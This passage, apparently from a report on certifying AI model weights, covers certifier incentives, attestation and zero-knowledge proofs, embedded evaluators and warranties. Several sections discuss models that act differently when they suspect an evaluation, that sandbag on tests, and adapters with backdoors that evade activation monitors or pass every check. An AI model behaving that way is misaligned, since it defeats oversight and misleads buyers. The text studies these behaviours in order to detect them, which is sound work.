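Competition among certifiers has also led to stricter or more precise grades. When Standard & Poor's began rating insurance companies, it set a stricter standard than the established agency, and insurers that were better than their existing grade indicated were more likely to seek a second rating. New sports card graders used finer grades than the established firm, and market prices reflected the differences. In both cases, the new grades helped good sellers stand out, which gave them a reason to pay for grading.

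Warning buyers about a conflict of interest isn't enough to protect them. Stock analysts' "buy" recommendations did worse when the analyst's own firm was helping to sell the shares, and investors didn't fully allow for this. Experiments that Dranove and Jin cite suggest that disclosing a conflict can make advice worse, because advisers feel freer to exaggerate.

The closest precedent for certifying AI models may be Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products. In 2009 the security researchers Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria argued that the scheme gave laboratories a reason to be lenient, because the vendor chose the laboratory and paid for the evaluation. The vendor also normally specifies which security claims the laboratory will test. In 2008 Anderson and two colleagues at Cambridge showed that criminals could tap card payment terminals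 to steal card details and PINs, although the industry had presented the terminals as evaluated under Common Criteria. This case doesn't show how often such evaluations fail.

### When sellers adapt to the test

Some grading schemes have led sellers to improve. Jin and Leslie found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20% after Los Angeles County made restaurants post hygiene grades in 1998. They credited cleaner kitchens more than diners' choice of restaurants. But in 2019 Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader challenged the result, because a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades appeared, and they found the same fall in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. Evidence from drinking water may be stronger. When Massachusetts required larger water suppliers to mail contamination reports to their customers, the suppliers' violations fell by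 30–44%.

Other sellers improved their scores without improving their product. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery by hospital and surgeon. They adjusted the rates for how sick patients were, but not perfectly, so surgeons could improve their scores by turning away the sickest. Dranove and three colleagues found that the report cards led hospitals to choose healthier patients for surgery, and that outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. Nursing homes responded to a similar program by shifting effort toward the kinds of care it reported. The reported care improved only slightly, while the unreported care got worse.

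In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests from clues such as steering wheel position and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. The official laboratory tests had failed to reveal it for years, although they measured exhaust emissions correctly.

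### The allegations against Delve

A certifier may also issue a report without doing the tests. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused the American startup Delve of arranging such reports for hundreds of companies. Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 audits, in which an accounting firm checks a company's claims about its security measures. Large customers often demand a SOC 2 report before they buy.

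In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026), who claims to work for one of Delve's clients, alleges that Delve supplied ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions before any independent review. The article also alleges that more than 99% of recent clients went through two audit firms that approved whatever they received, and that a public web page listed the company's security measures before it had done any work. According to the consulting firm Development Corporate, an analysis of 494 leaked reports found identical standard passages in 99.8% of them, including the same grammatical errors.

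Delve denies faking evidence or issuing reports itself. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that licensed outside auditors test the security measures and write the final reports, that its sample minutes are only starting points, and that similar wording is normal because every company follows the same standards. In April its founders acknowledged that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik announced that Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, stopping automation that touched audits, and offering free repeat audits. He also called the leak a targeted cyberattack and accused the anonymous writer of fabricating claims. By then Delve had left Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed it (The Tech, 2026).

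The allegations were unproven at that point. Shared wording is weak evidence, since honest auditors also use templates and can repeat a template's mistakes. Records showing which tests an auditor ran at a particular company, and when, would be much better evidence for either side. But by Delve's own account, customers could edit a draft report before the auditor issued the final one, and they could choose an auditor from Delve's network. An auditor who gets most of its work through such a network has a reason to please the company that runs it.

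Clients had reasons not to look closely either. The anonymous writer's company knew that the ready-made policies were inaccurate and adopted them anyway, because rewriting them would have taken too long. It had also bargained the price down from $15,000 to $6,000, with a second certification and a security test included. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that companies that relied on the reports may be liable if the reports are flawed.

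### Questions to ask a certifier

These cases suggest eight questions for anyone who vouches for an AI model. Some of the evidence applies to models better than the rest.

1. **Who chooses and pays you?** Gujarat provides the strongest evidence here, because it comes from a randomized experiment. A certifier of models has the same reason to please a seller who can take its business elsewhere. But no regulator can make every developer accept an assigned certifier. A large buyer, or a catalog that requires certificates, could choose the certifier and collect the fee itself. Better incentives would make certifiers report what they find, but would not help them find a backdoor their tools can't detect.

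2. **How often do sound models pass, and how often do tainted ones?** Edelman's condition applies to any certificate. He could test it because SiteAdvisor had measured how sites really behaved, whereas nobody has a comparable list of which released models have backdoors. A certifier can estimate both rates only on test models.

3. **Who checks your work?** The engineers in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again, but a second scan of a model may have the same blind spots as the first. Car inspections offer a better precedent. Inspectors there sometimes pass dirty cars to attract business, so many local authorities send in test cars anonymously. A group of buyers could similarly submit models with known backdoors under an ordinary customer's name. If a certifier misses half of such models, five of them will expose at least one miss about 97% of the time.

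4. **What exactly does the certificate cover?** TRUSTe's users trusted its seal for more than TRUSTe had checked. A buyer of models can easily make the same mistake, for instance by taking a certificate for good record-keeping as evidence that the weights have no backdoor. It also helps to ask for the scores behind a pass. Lizzeri's theory explains why a certifier might prefer to keep them private, but it doesn't show that any particular certifier is hiding something.

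5. **Has anyone else examined this model?** Suppose three certifiers would each pass a tainted model 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A seller who tries all three has a 27% chance of getting at least one pass. Bond issuers shop around in this way, and sellers of models could too. A buyer can ask the seller to disclose every certifier it approached, though a dishonest one may lie.

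6. **Could the seller or the model recognize your test?** Volkswagen's case carries over closely, since some models already behave differently when they suspect an evaluation. Testing on real requests from the buyer's records is the nearest equivalent to driving on ordinary roads. The report cards suggest a related check, which is whether the certifier tests the uses the buyer cares about or only those the seller has prepared for.

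7. **When do you look again, and why have you withdrawn certificates?** The TRUSTe case shows that a promise of yearly reviews isn't enough. Yearly reviews matter most for hosted models, which can change after certification.

8. **Can I see the test records?** The allegations against Delve are a reason to ask, even though they are unproven. A certifier that really tested a model will have dated records of the inputs it used and the answers it got. Buyers of models have an advantage over companies that rely on SOC 2 reports, because they can't easily repeat an inspection of someone else's offices but can rerun a few of the recorded tests on the same weights.

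## What a certificate for model weights can attest

A certificate for a model's weights can make any of four claims:

1. This is the file that the certifier examined.
2. The developer trained it in the stated way on the stated data.
3. It passed the stated tests.
4. It cannot do a stated thing.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

### Which file the certifier examined

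This is the easiest claim to support. The certifier signs a list of hashes, as a publisher would, and a buyer can check a download against the list in minutes.

A customer of a hosted model has no file to hash, but some hardware can attest to what software it has loaded. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes chips that run software in a sealed part of memory, which the machine's owner can't read or alter. When the software starts, the hardware signs a record of what was loaded, and the customer can check this record before sending any data. The record identifies the model only if it covers the weights as well as the program that runs them.

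A provider could also prove that a particular answer came from the certified weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to the weights and to the numbers the model computed for that answer, so it can't change either afterwards without detection. The customer then picks random paths through the network, and the provider reveals the numbers along them so that the customer can check the arithmetic. Such checks could expose resellers that swap in a different model, a practice researchers have already found.

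### How the developer trained it

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes ways for a developer to convince an outsider that certain data produced a set of weights. In one method, a checker tests copies of the model saved during training to see whether they do unusually well on examples the model had just seen, an effect that fades as training continues. In experiments, the methods caught every known attack on an earlier type of training proof.

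Developers who want to keep their data private could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. Generating these proofs for training is slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes for each training step of an old image classifier, and describes proving every step for a large language model as impractical. Proving only the training of an adapter is faster. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step, depending on the adapter's size. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take about 47 to 87 hours if proved one after another, though checking the final proof takes a fifth of a second.

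Hardware attestation is much faster. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) runs an operation such as fine-tuning inside a sealed virtual machine, which hashes the data and weights that go in and the weights that come out. The hardware then signs a statement linking the hashes. This added less than 11% to the running time of common operations on Intel and NVIDIA chips. The buyer has to trust both manufacturers, and the design doesn't defend against physical tampering.

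*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes another option for a contractor that fine-tunes a model on ordinary chips. The contractor trains at full speed and records commitments during training, and secure hardware later recomputes parts of the work to check them.

An accurate training record doesn't guarantee that the data was clean, because a developer could prove exactly how it trained a model without knowing that someone had poisoned the data. If somebody later discovers poison in a public dataset, buyers can use the record to find out whether their model was trained on that dataset.

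### Which tests it passed

Most evidence about tests comes from ordinary written reports, which are easy to produce. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) began its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by listing what OpenAI had provided, including the final model, a version without its usual guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning. The list lets readers judge what METR could have found.

Readers still have to trust that the evaluator reported the scores correctly and that the developer didn't prepare the model for the questions. Liang and colleagues address both problems:

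1. The auditor decides how to score the model and which scores are acceptable.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test questions.
4. The developer runs the test and proves the score in zero knowledge.

Because the questions come after the commitment, the developer can't adjust the weights to suit them. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover the main operations, which Liang and colleagues measured separately. The proof applies to a copy of the model whose weights are rounded to integers, so a careful certificate would name that copy.

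The proof makes a score hard to fake, but it doesn't improve the test. If a model deliberately underperforms on a hacking test, its developer could still produce a valid proof of the low score.

### What the model cannot do

A mathematical guarantee can rule out a specific behavior for every possible input, so nobody has to guess the trigger. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) provides such a guarantee for adapters. Its method closes off one channel that a backdoor could use, but doesn't try to detect the backdoor.

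Some safety monitors apply a fixed formula to a model's activations, and certain patterns in the activations don't affect the result. A malicious adapter could respond to those patterns without being detected. For example, if the activations were three numbers and the monitor read only the first two, an ordinary adapter could still respond to the third. ServeGuard prevents this by restricting the adapter's input to what the monitor reads.

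In general, the monitor multiplies the activations x by a public table of numbers, M. An adapter normally multiplies them by a table A, which selects what to read, and then by a table B, which turns the result into a change in the model's processing. ServeGuard requires the publisher to build A as C × M, where C is another table. The adapter's effect is then

B × A × x = B × C × M × x

The publisher proves in zero knowledge that the adapter's matrix A equals C × M, where M is the monitor's matrix, without revealing A or C. If the monitor can't detect a pattern δ, then M × δ = 0. It follows that A × δ = 0, so adding δ to the activations doesn't change what the adapter does. Buyers calculate M themselves from the base model, which has to be public, so a publisher can't substitute a weaker monitor.

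Dahlem and Vieira chose this approach because inspecting adapters didn't work. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, their basic monitor misses 640 of the 768 activation dimensions. An honest adapter had 88% of its strength in those dimensions and a random one had 91%, so heavy use of them isn't a sign of a backdoor.

The full procedure was run only on GPT-2, where the proof took 555 seconds to produce and 4.1 seconds to check. Measurements of what monitors miss covered eight models with up to 7 billion weights. In a model with 0.5 billion weights, restricted adapters kept 98–99% of the benefit of ordinary ones on two instruction-following tasks, even when the monitor saw only a quarter of the dimensions.

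The guarantee covers only what the adapter adds to one part of each layer, the part that determines what information the layer reads. The base model can still respond to patterns the monitor misses. With a quarter of the dimensions visible, the best monitor missed none of the base model's response, another missed 43%, and a randomly chosen one missed 89%, so a certificate gives little assurance unless it names a good monitor.

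An adapter can also pass while containing a backdoor that uses patterns visible to the monitor. Dahlem and Vieira built such an adapter, and it passed every check even though it affected the model's output seven times as strongly when the trigger was present. The monitor had enough information to detect this trigger, but someone would still have had to recognize it as suspicious.

A certifier can also vouch for limits enforced outside the weights. For example, it could confirm that a purchasing assistant has no permission to place orders over $5,000 or send data to outside addresses. Ordinary security checks are enough for this, and the limits hold whether or not the model has a backdoor. But such a certificate applies to only one installation, and the model's answers could still be harmful.

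### What voids a certificate

Any change to the weights creates a file that the certifier hasn't examined. Fine-tuning can undo safety training or activate a backdoor designed to respond to it. Merging, which combines the weights of several models, can bring in another model's defects. Compression can weaken a certified property. In one of Dahlem and Vieira's tests, a backdoored adapter's signal was about 100 times as strong as a clean one's when they stored the weights as 8-bit numbers, but only 1.5 times as strong with 4-bit numbers. A changed chat template can add a backdoor without any change to the weights, so the certificate has to cover the template as well.

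PAL\*M can attest that a compressed file came from the certified one through a stated program, so the buyer doesn't always have to start again, but would still need to repeat the tests. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), an assessment catalog from the German research organization Fraunhofer, asks developers to plan for later changes separately in areas such as fairness and reliability.

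A useful certificate should therefore state:

- the hash of every file, including the template and any adapter or program code;
- what access the certifier had, such as whether it could train a copy of the model;
- each test, its result, and how often it catches tainted models and flags sound ones;
- the date of the examination and when the certificate expires;
- who paid, and whether the seller could remove anything from the report.

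An expiry date on a certificate makes sense even if the file never changes, because tests improve. A certifier that examined a model in January 2026 couldn't have used the scanner that Microsoft published in February.

### Standards and legal requirements

Buyers may come across two certificates, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organization manages its AI work, including how it assigns responsibility and assesses risks. The certificate attests to none of the four claims about a particular set of weights. AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company introduced in 2025, is closer to what a model buyer needs because it combines a review of a company's safeguards with technical tests. But it covers AI agents, so the results depend on the instructions and filters around the model as well as the weights. Under both standards,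 the company seeking the certificate normally pays the auditor.

The law requires outside assessment only in some cases. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers can assess most high-risk systems themselves, including software that screens job applicants. An outside body must assess some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. New York City requires an independent bias audit before an employer uses certain automated hiring tools. California requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess their most capable models, but doesn't require them to use any. None of these rules specifically requires a search for backdoors.

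### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some assessors now examine a developer's work from inside the company. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that testing only the finished model is not enough, partly because a model can do harm inside the company before release. Safety also depends on the company's own monitoring, which an outsider with access only to the model can't examine.

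In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR publishes its own results, and evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI followed in November with a pilot involving METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on scope, disputes and conflicts of interest. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months and can publicly explain the limits of its work, as it announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

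OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise.

| Assessment | Access | Control over publication |
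|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Models and their reasoning, through an interface | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Similar to an employee's | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact |
| OpenAI's pilot, from November 2026 | Within an agreed scope | Assessors publish; OpenAI can redact and request delays |

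How assessors are paid also varies. METR has not charged AI companies for past evaluations, but it has accepted free access and computing credits. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a policy of offering to pay assessors regardless of their findings. This removes the most direct reason to please OpenAI, but an assessor that wants to be invited back may still be lenient.

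METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is a good example of an assessor explaining the limits of its work. It says that the review was relatively lightweight and based only on the Risk Report. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, so the conclusion may not hold for the next model. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

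METR had more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it couldn't show readers more of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which kinds of evidence were missing. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

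These assessments tell a buyer something about the developer. They don't certify a file that someone else has downloaded, fine-tuned and reposted.

### Sending certifiers models with planted behaviors

An independent certifier with access to a model may still be poor at finding hidden behavior. One way to measure this skill is to regularly send certifiers models with known planted behaviors and publish how many each certifier catches, which would serve a similar purpose to the rechecks in Gujarat. This design is an inference from the evidence on certifiers and detection methods, and no one has tested it.

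An industry group or a large catalog could test certifiers by commissioning models with hidden behaviors and submitting them through ordinary customers. It would also submit sound models, so that a certifier couldn't get a perfect score by flagging everything. AuditBench shows that researchers can produce dozens of suitable models, but the test would need new, secret ones because certifiers could learn to recognize public models.

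The number needed depends on how much error the organizers accept. Suppose they want to distinguish a certifier that catches 80% of tainted models from one that catches 50%, and they set a pass mark:

| Tainted models sent | Catches needed to pass | Chance that a 50% catcher passes | Chance that an 80% catcher fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 17% | 12% |
| 18 | 13 | 4.8% | 13% |
| 28 | 19 | 4.4% | 3.9% |

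Keeping both errors below 5% requires at least 28 tainted models. This assumes that detecting one tainted model is independent of detecting another, so the planted behaviors have to vary. Separate ratings for backdoors, sandbagging and misaligned dispositions would require 28 models each, or 84 in total.

The organizers would need a similar number of sound models, because even a certifier that flagged none of 28 could plausibly have a false positive rate of up to about 10%. The organizers should also repeat the exercise, because if ten certifiers each catch only 50% of models with hidden behaviors, there is a 36% chance that at least one passes by luck.

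The organizers would have to pay for all these examinations. At an invented price of $10,000 each, examining 28 tainted and 28 sound models would cost $560,000 per certifier. That is too much for most buyers, but a group of them might be able to afford it and could spread the submissions over a year or two.

Embedded assessors need a different test, since nobody can send them a fake company. The developer could plant a behavior in one of its own models, as Anthropic did for its blind audit in 2025, and see whether the assessors find it. Either test would measure only how well assessors find the kinds of behavior that the organizers thought to plant, and a saboteur could choose a different kind.

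## Asking the seller for a warranty

A warranty is a seller's promise to pay if the product fails in a stated way. The seller stakes its own money, unlike a certifier, who vouches for someone else's model. A warranty compensates the buyer, and it can also reveal what the seller knows, because the promise costs more to a seller who expects failures. Hidden behavior makes warranties less effective at both, and the usual contracts for AI models offer little protection against it.

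### How a promise to pay can reveal quality

Suppose 1% of sound models and 20% of tainted ones fail in a way that everyone can see. A seller who promises to pay the buyer $100,000 if the model fails this way can expect to pay $1,000 on a sound model and $20,000 on a tainted one. If buyers will pay $10,000 more for a model they believe is sound, the seller of a sound model gains $9,000 by making the promise, while the seller of a tainted one loses $10,000. Only sellers of sound models make the promise, so buyers can treat it as evidence that a model is sound.

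In general, a payout W separates the two kinds of seller when

W × (sound failure rate) < gain from being taken for sound < W × (tainted failure rate)

With a $100,000 payout, the seller's gain from offering the warranty has to be between $1,000 and $20,000. If it is larger, sellers of tainted models offer the warranty too, and buyers learn nothing from it. In the earlier lemons example, a model that buyers knew to be sound sold for $80,000 more than a tainted one, so the payout would have to exceed $400,000 to deter sellers of tainted models.

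The economist Michael Spence published a model of this kind in 1977. In his version, many sellers compete, the better ones offer larger warranties, and buyers know from the market which warranties go with which quality. Buyers of AI models don't know this, because nobody has a record of which models turned out to be tainted.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that a warranty can work without such a record, even if there is only one seller. Suppose a model is worth $100,000 if it works and nothing if it fails. The seller charges $100,000 and promises a full refund if it fails. The buyer is fully covered, so the model's quality no longer matters to them. If sound models fail 1% of the time and tainted ones 20%, the seller keeps an average of $99,000 from a sound model and $80,000 from a tainted one, and so still has a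 reason to supply sound models.

A seller might instead charge $95,000 and promise only $50,000. That would be a good deal for the buyer if the model were sound. But the seller of a sound model would keep only $94,500 on average, less than with the full warranty, while the seller of a tainted one would keep $85,000, more than with the full warranty. A buyer who works this out will conclude that the model is tainted and refuse the offer. In Grossman's theory, every seller therefore ends up offering full cover, and the buyer is protected without ever learning which kind of model they bought.

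### When few failures come to light

Both theories assume that buyer and seller can tell when the product has failed. Suppose buyers notice a failure and trace it to the model only 5% of the time. The $100,000 promise then costs the seller $50 on a sound model and $1,000 on a tainted one. The payout would have to be 20 times larger to restore the original costs.

| Failures noticed and traced | Cost of a $100,000 promise, sound model | Cost, tainted model | Payout needed to restore the original costs |
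|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| 50% | $500 | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| 5% | $50 | $1,000 | $2 million |
| 1% | $10 | $200 | $10 million |

In the lemons example, the payout would have to exceed $8 million if 5% of failures came to light.

In *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Golding (1982) reached a similar result for buyers who never claim. The quality a seller has reason to supply depends on the payout multiplied by the share of failures that lead to a claim. If nobody claims, a seller without a reputation to protect has no reason to supply any quality.

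Golding also found that sellers don't necessarily benefit from making claims easy. In his model, buyers claim only if the payout is worth the time claiming takes. If a seller doubles the payout and makes claiming take four times as long, half as many buyers claim. The advertised payout is twice as large, but the warranty costs the seller the same and is no better evidence of quality. A buyer should therefore ask what proof a claim requires before treating a large payout as a sign of quality.

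### How hidden behavior strains a warranty

The most obvious difficulty with a warranty is proving that the seller breached it. Palfrey and Romer, in *Warranties, performance, and the resolution of buyer-seller disputes*, model how disputes depend on how well each side can observe the product's true quality. When a model has a hidden behavior, both sides may be unable to observe that quality. Dranove and Jin note that warranties usually cover narrow events such as complete failure, and that they are uncommon for professional services, whose quality clients struggle to judge even afterwards. A buyer that keeps the model's inputs and outputs has a better chance of proving its case, because it can run the same input again.

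A dormant backdoor doesn't make a model fail more often, so until the trigger appears, a warranty costs the seller of a backdoored model the same as the seller of a clean one. Whoever controls the trigger can wait until the warranty expires.

One way around this is to make the seller pay when someone finds a backdoor, rather than when it does damage. Grossman also considers guarantees of facts that anyone can check after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond. A seller of models could similarly promise to pay if anyone demonstrates a working trigger in the delivered weights within five years. This would give the buyer a reason to rescan the weights as scanners improve. The contract would have to specify what counts as a trigger and whether it covers natural Trojans, which nobody planted. The warranty still wouldn't deter someone who planted a backdoor that no scanner can find.

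The harm may also exceed what the seller can pay. If 5% of failures are discovered, a $2 million promise should cost the seller of a tainted model $20,000 on average. But a seller that owns only $200,000 can't lose more than that, so the promise costs it $2,000 on average. A small developer can therefore promise a large payout without taking on much more risk, and the buyer may never collect it.

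Grossman assumes that buyers have no influence on whether the product fails, but a company that fine-tunes a model may damage it. A dishonest buyer could also plant a trigger and then claim on the warranty. Sellers will therefore want to exclude altered models, which would leave many business customers without cover. A sealed copy of the original helps settle such disputes, because both sides can test whether the fault was there before the buyer changed the model. If fine-tuning activated the backdoor, they would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the sealed copy.

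An attacker who expects not to be found, such as one who posts a backdoored model under a false name, can offer a generous warranty at no cost. A warranty also can't signal the absence of defects the seller doesn't know about, but it still protects the buyer from the resulting loss.

### Do better products carry better warranties?

Cars and appliances are much easier to cover under warranty than AI models, because owners notice a breakdown and a mechanic can usually find the cause. Even for these products, studies disagree about whether better quality comes with a better warranty.

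Owen and Cooper's *The Role of Bundled Maintenance Warranties* cites two studies that found a link between warranties and reliability for several kinds of consumer goods, and three similar studies that did not support it. Menezes's *Developing and Measuring the Concept of Warranty Premium* cites a 1983 study in which the less reliable products had the better warranties in some categories.

The results for cars are also inconsistent. *Warranty, quality and price in the US automobile market* (Douglas, Glennon and Lane, 1993) attributes a negative relationship between warranty and quality among American cars to differences in manufacturers' costs and buyers' preferences. *Warranty Length, Product Reliability, and Secondary Markets* finds that, in US data, the makers of the most and the least reliable cars tend to offer the longest warranties. The paper's explanation is that makers of unreliable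 cars can limit the cost of a long warranty by buying back used cars. According to *Warranty Signalling and Reputation*, a worse product may also have a longer warranty because buyers know less about the reliability of a new brand than about that of an established one.

*Product Quality and Information in the Used Car Market* (Lacko, 1986), a Federal Trade Commission staff report, comes closer to the lemons problem. It compared used cars by their owners' ratings of mechanical condition, whether they had needed repairs, and how much the repairs cost. Among cars up to seven years old, those sold with a warranty were no better than the rest on any of the three measures, but buyers paid about 10% more for them.

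The theory may still hold, because Lacko concluded that sellers of these newer cars knew no more about their quality than buyers did, so they had nothing to signal. He did find signs of a lemons market among cars aged eight to fifteen years. Those bought through newspaper ads were 25 percentage points more likely to have needed repairs than those bought from friends and relatives. But only 14 of the older cars in the sample had a warranty, too few to show whether warranties helped.

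Buyers seem to value warranties. *Service Competition and Product Quality in the U.S. Automobile Industry* estimates that the typical buyer will pay about $850 for an extra year of cover. Using survey data that included 1,173 new-car buyers, Choi (2006) found evidence in *Consumers' perception of a warranty as a signal of quality* that these buyers treat a warranty as a sign of quality as well as insurance. Choi also points to Hyundai, which extended its engine and transmission warranty from five to ten years in 1999. Its share of the US market rose from 1.1% to 4% over the following years, although other changes may have contributed.

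A long warranty may attract customers even if the seller's product is no better than others. Someone buying a model should therefore value a warranty mainly for the money they could realistically collect.

### What contracts offer now

Open-weight models usually come without a warranty. Many developers use the Apache 2.0 license, under which they supply their work "WITHOUT WARRANTIES OR CONDITIONS OF ANY KIND". The MIT license, which DeepSeek used for R1, similarly provides software "WITHOUT WARRANTY OF ANY KIND". Meta's Llama licenses also provide the models "AS IS" and make users responsible for deciding whether the models suit their purpose.

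These disclaimers don't necessarily protect a saboteur. The Apache license limits liability only as far as the law allows, and it lists deliberate and grossly negligent acts as possible exceptions. A victim would still have to find the saboteur and prove what happened.

The Apache license also lets anyone who redistributes the work sell a warranty for it, as long as they do so on their own behalf. A company could therefore examine a free model, repackage it and charge for a promise to compensate buyers if the model turns out to have a backdoor. Buyers could then claim against that company even if the original developer accepted no liability.

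Commercial providers offer more protection, but mostly against a different risk. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all offered some business customers an indemnity, a promise to cover certain legal claims by outsiders. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 covered claims that its services "infringe any third party intellectual property right". This indemnity would apply if a novelist sued a customer over the model's training data, but not if a backdoor let a thief into the customer's network.

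The same terms limited OpenAI's liability for most other claims to what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. A customer who paid $60,000 a year could recover at most $60,000 on such a claim, far less than the $2 million that would restore the signal in the earlier example. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms.

Companies that sell AI agents may also make their customers bear the losses those agents cause. JPMorgan does this with its AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French article on who will pay when agents go wrong.

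### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will soon prevent sellers from using a contract to disclaim liability for some kinds of harm. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, as Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) explain in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product.

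The rules are due to apply from December 9, 2026. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished changing their national laws, and another twelve of the 27 member states had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Austria's government still had not sent a bill to parliament on December 4, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). A victim generally can't rely on an EU directive directly in a claim against a private company, so until a country passes its own law, its courts have to apply the existing one.

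The directive covers products that come onto the market after December 8, 2026. It may also cover an older model that someone substantially modifies or updates after that date, as the law firm Jones Day explains in *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Manufacturers can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to provide a security update, while they still control the software.

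The directive mainly protects people, not businesses. Victims can claim for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. They can't claim for purely financial losses or for damage to property used only for business. If a backdoored model let thieves steal from a bank, the bank couldn't use the directive to recover the money. A patient injured because a backdoor made a model miss a tumor might be able to claim.

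The directive makes some of these claims easier to prove. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and present it in an understandable form. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or caused the harm, the claimant can instead show that this is likely. The court can then presume it unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Claims normally expire ten years after the product came onto the market, but victims have up to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. This leaves more time for a dormant trigger to come to light than most warranties would.

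A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. An honest developer might use this defense if its model contained a backdoor that no existing scanner could find. Countries can choose not to allow it. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defense while Germany keeps it for most products, so the outcome could depend on where the victim sues.

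The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity". A hobbyist who posts a model for free would probably qualify. A company that charges for a model would not. Neither would one that takes users' personal data in return, unless it uses the data only for purposes such as improving the software's security. It is less clear how courts will treat a large company that gives its weights away to attract customers for other services, or weights released under a license that restricts their use.

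The exemption doesn't cover a business that builds the free model into its own product. ActuIA explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even if it wasn't at fault. It could have to compensate victims of a hidden behavior it didn't know about, without being able to recover the money from the volunteer who posted the model. The company therefore has a strong reason to test free models before using them.

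The EU had planned a separate law to make it easier to sue over harm from AI when someone was at fault, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left, including how to divide responsibility among the companies that build and supply an AI system. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers were split in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back.

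### Insurance

A buyer who can't get a warranty can ask an insurer to take on the risk. The buyer's cyber policy may pay for a break-in without anyone having to prove that a model caused it, which avoids much of the difficulty of tracing a failure. But insurance gives developers no reason to supply a sound model unless the premium depends on which model the buyer uses.

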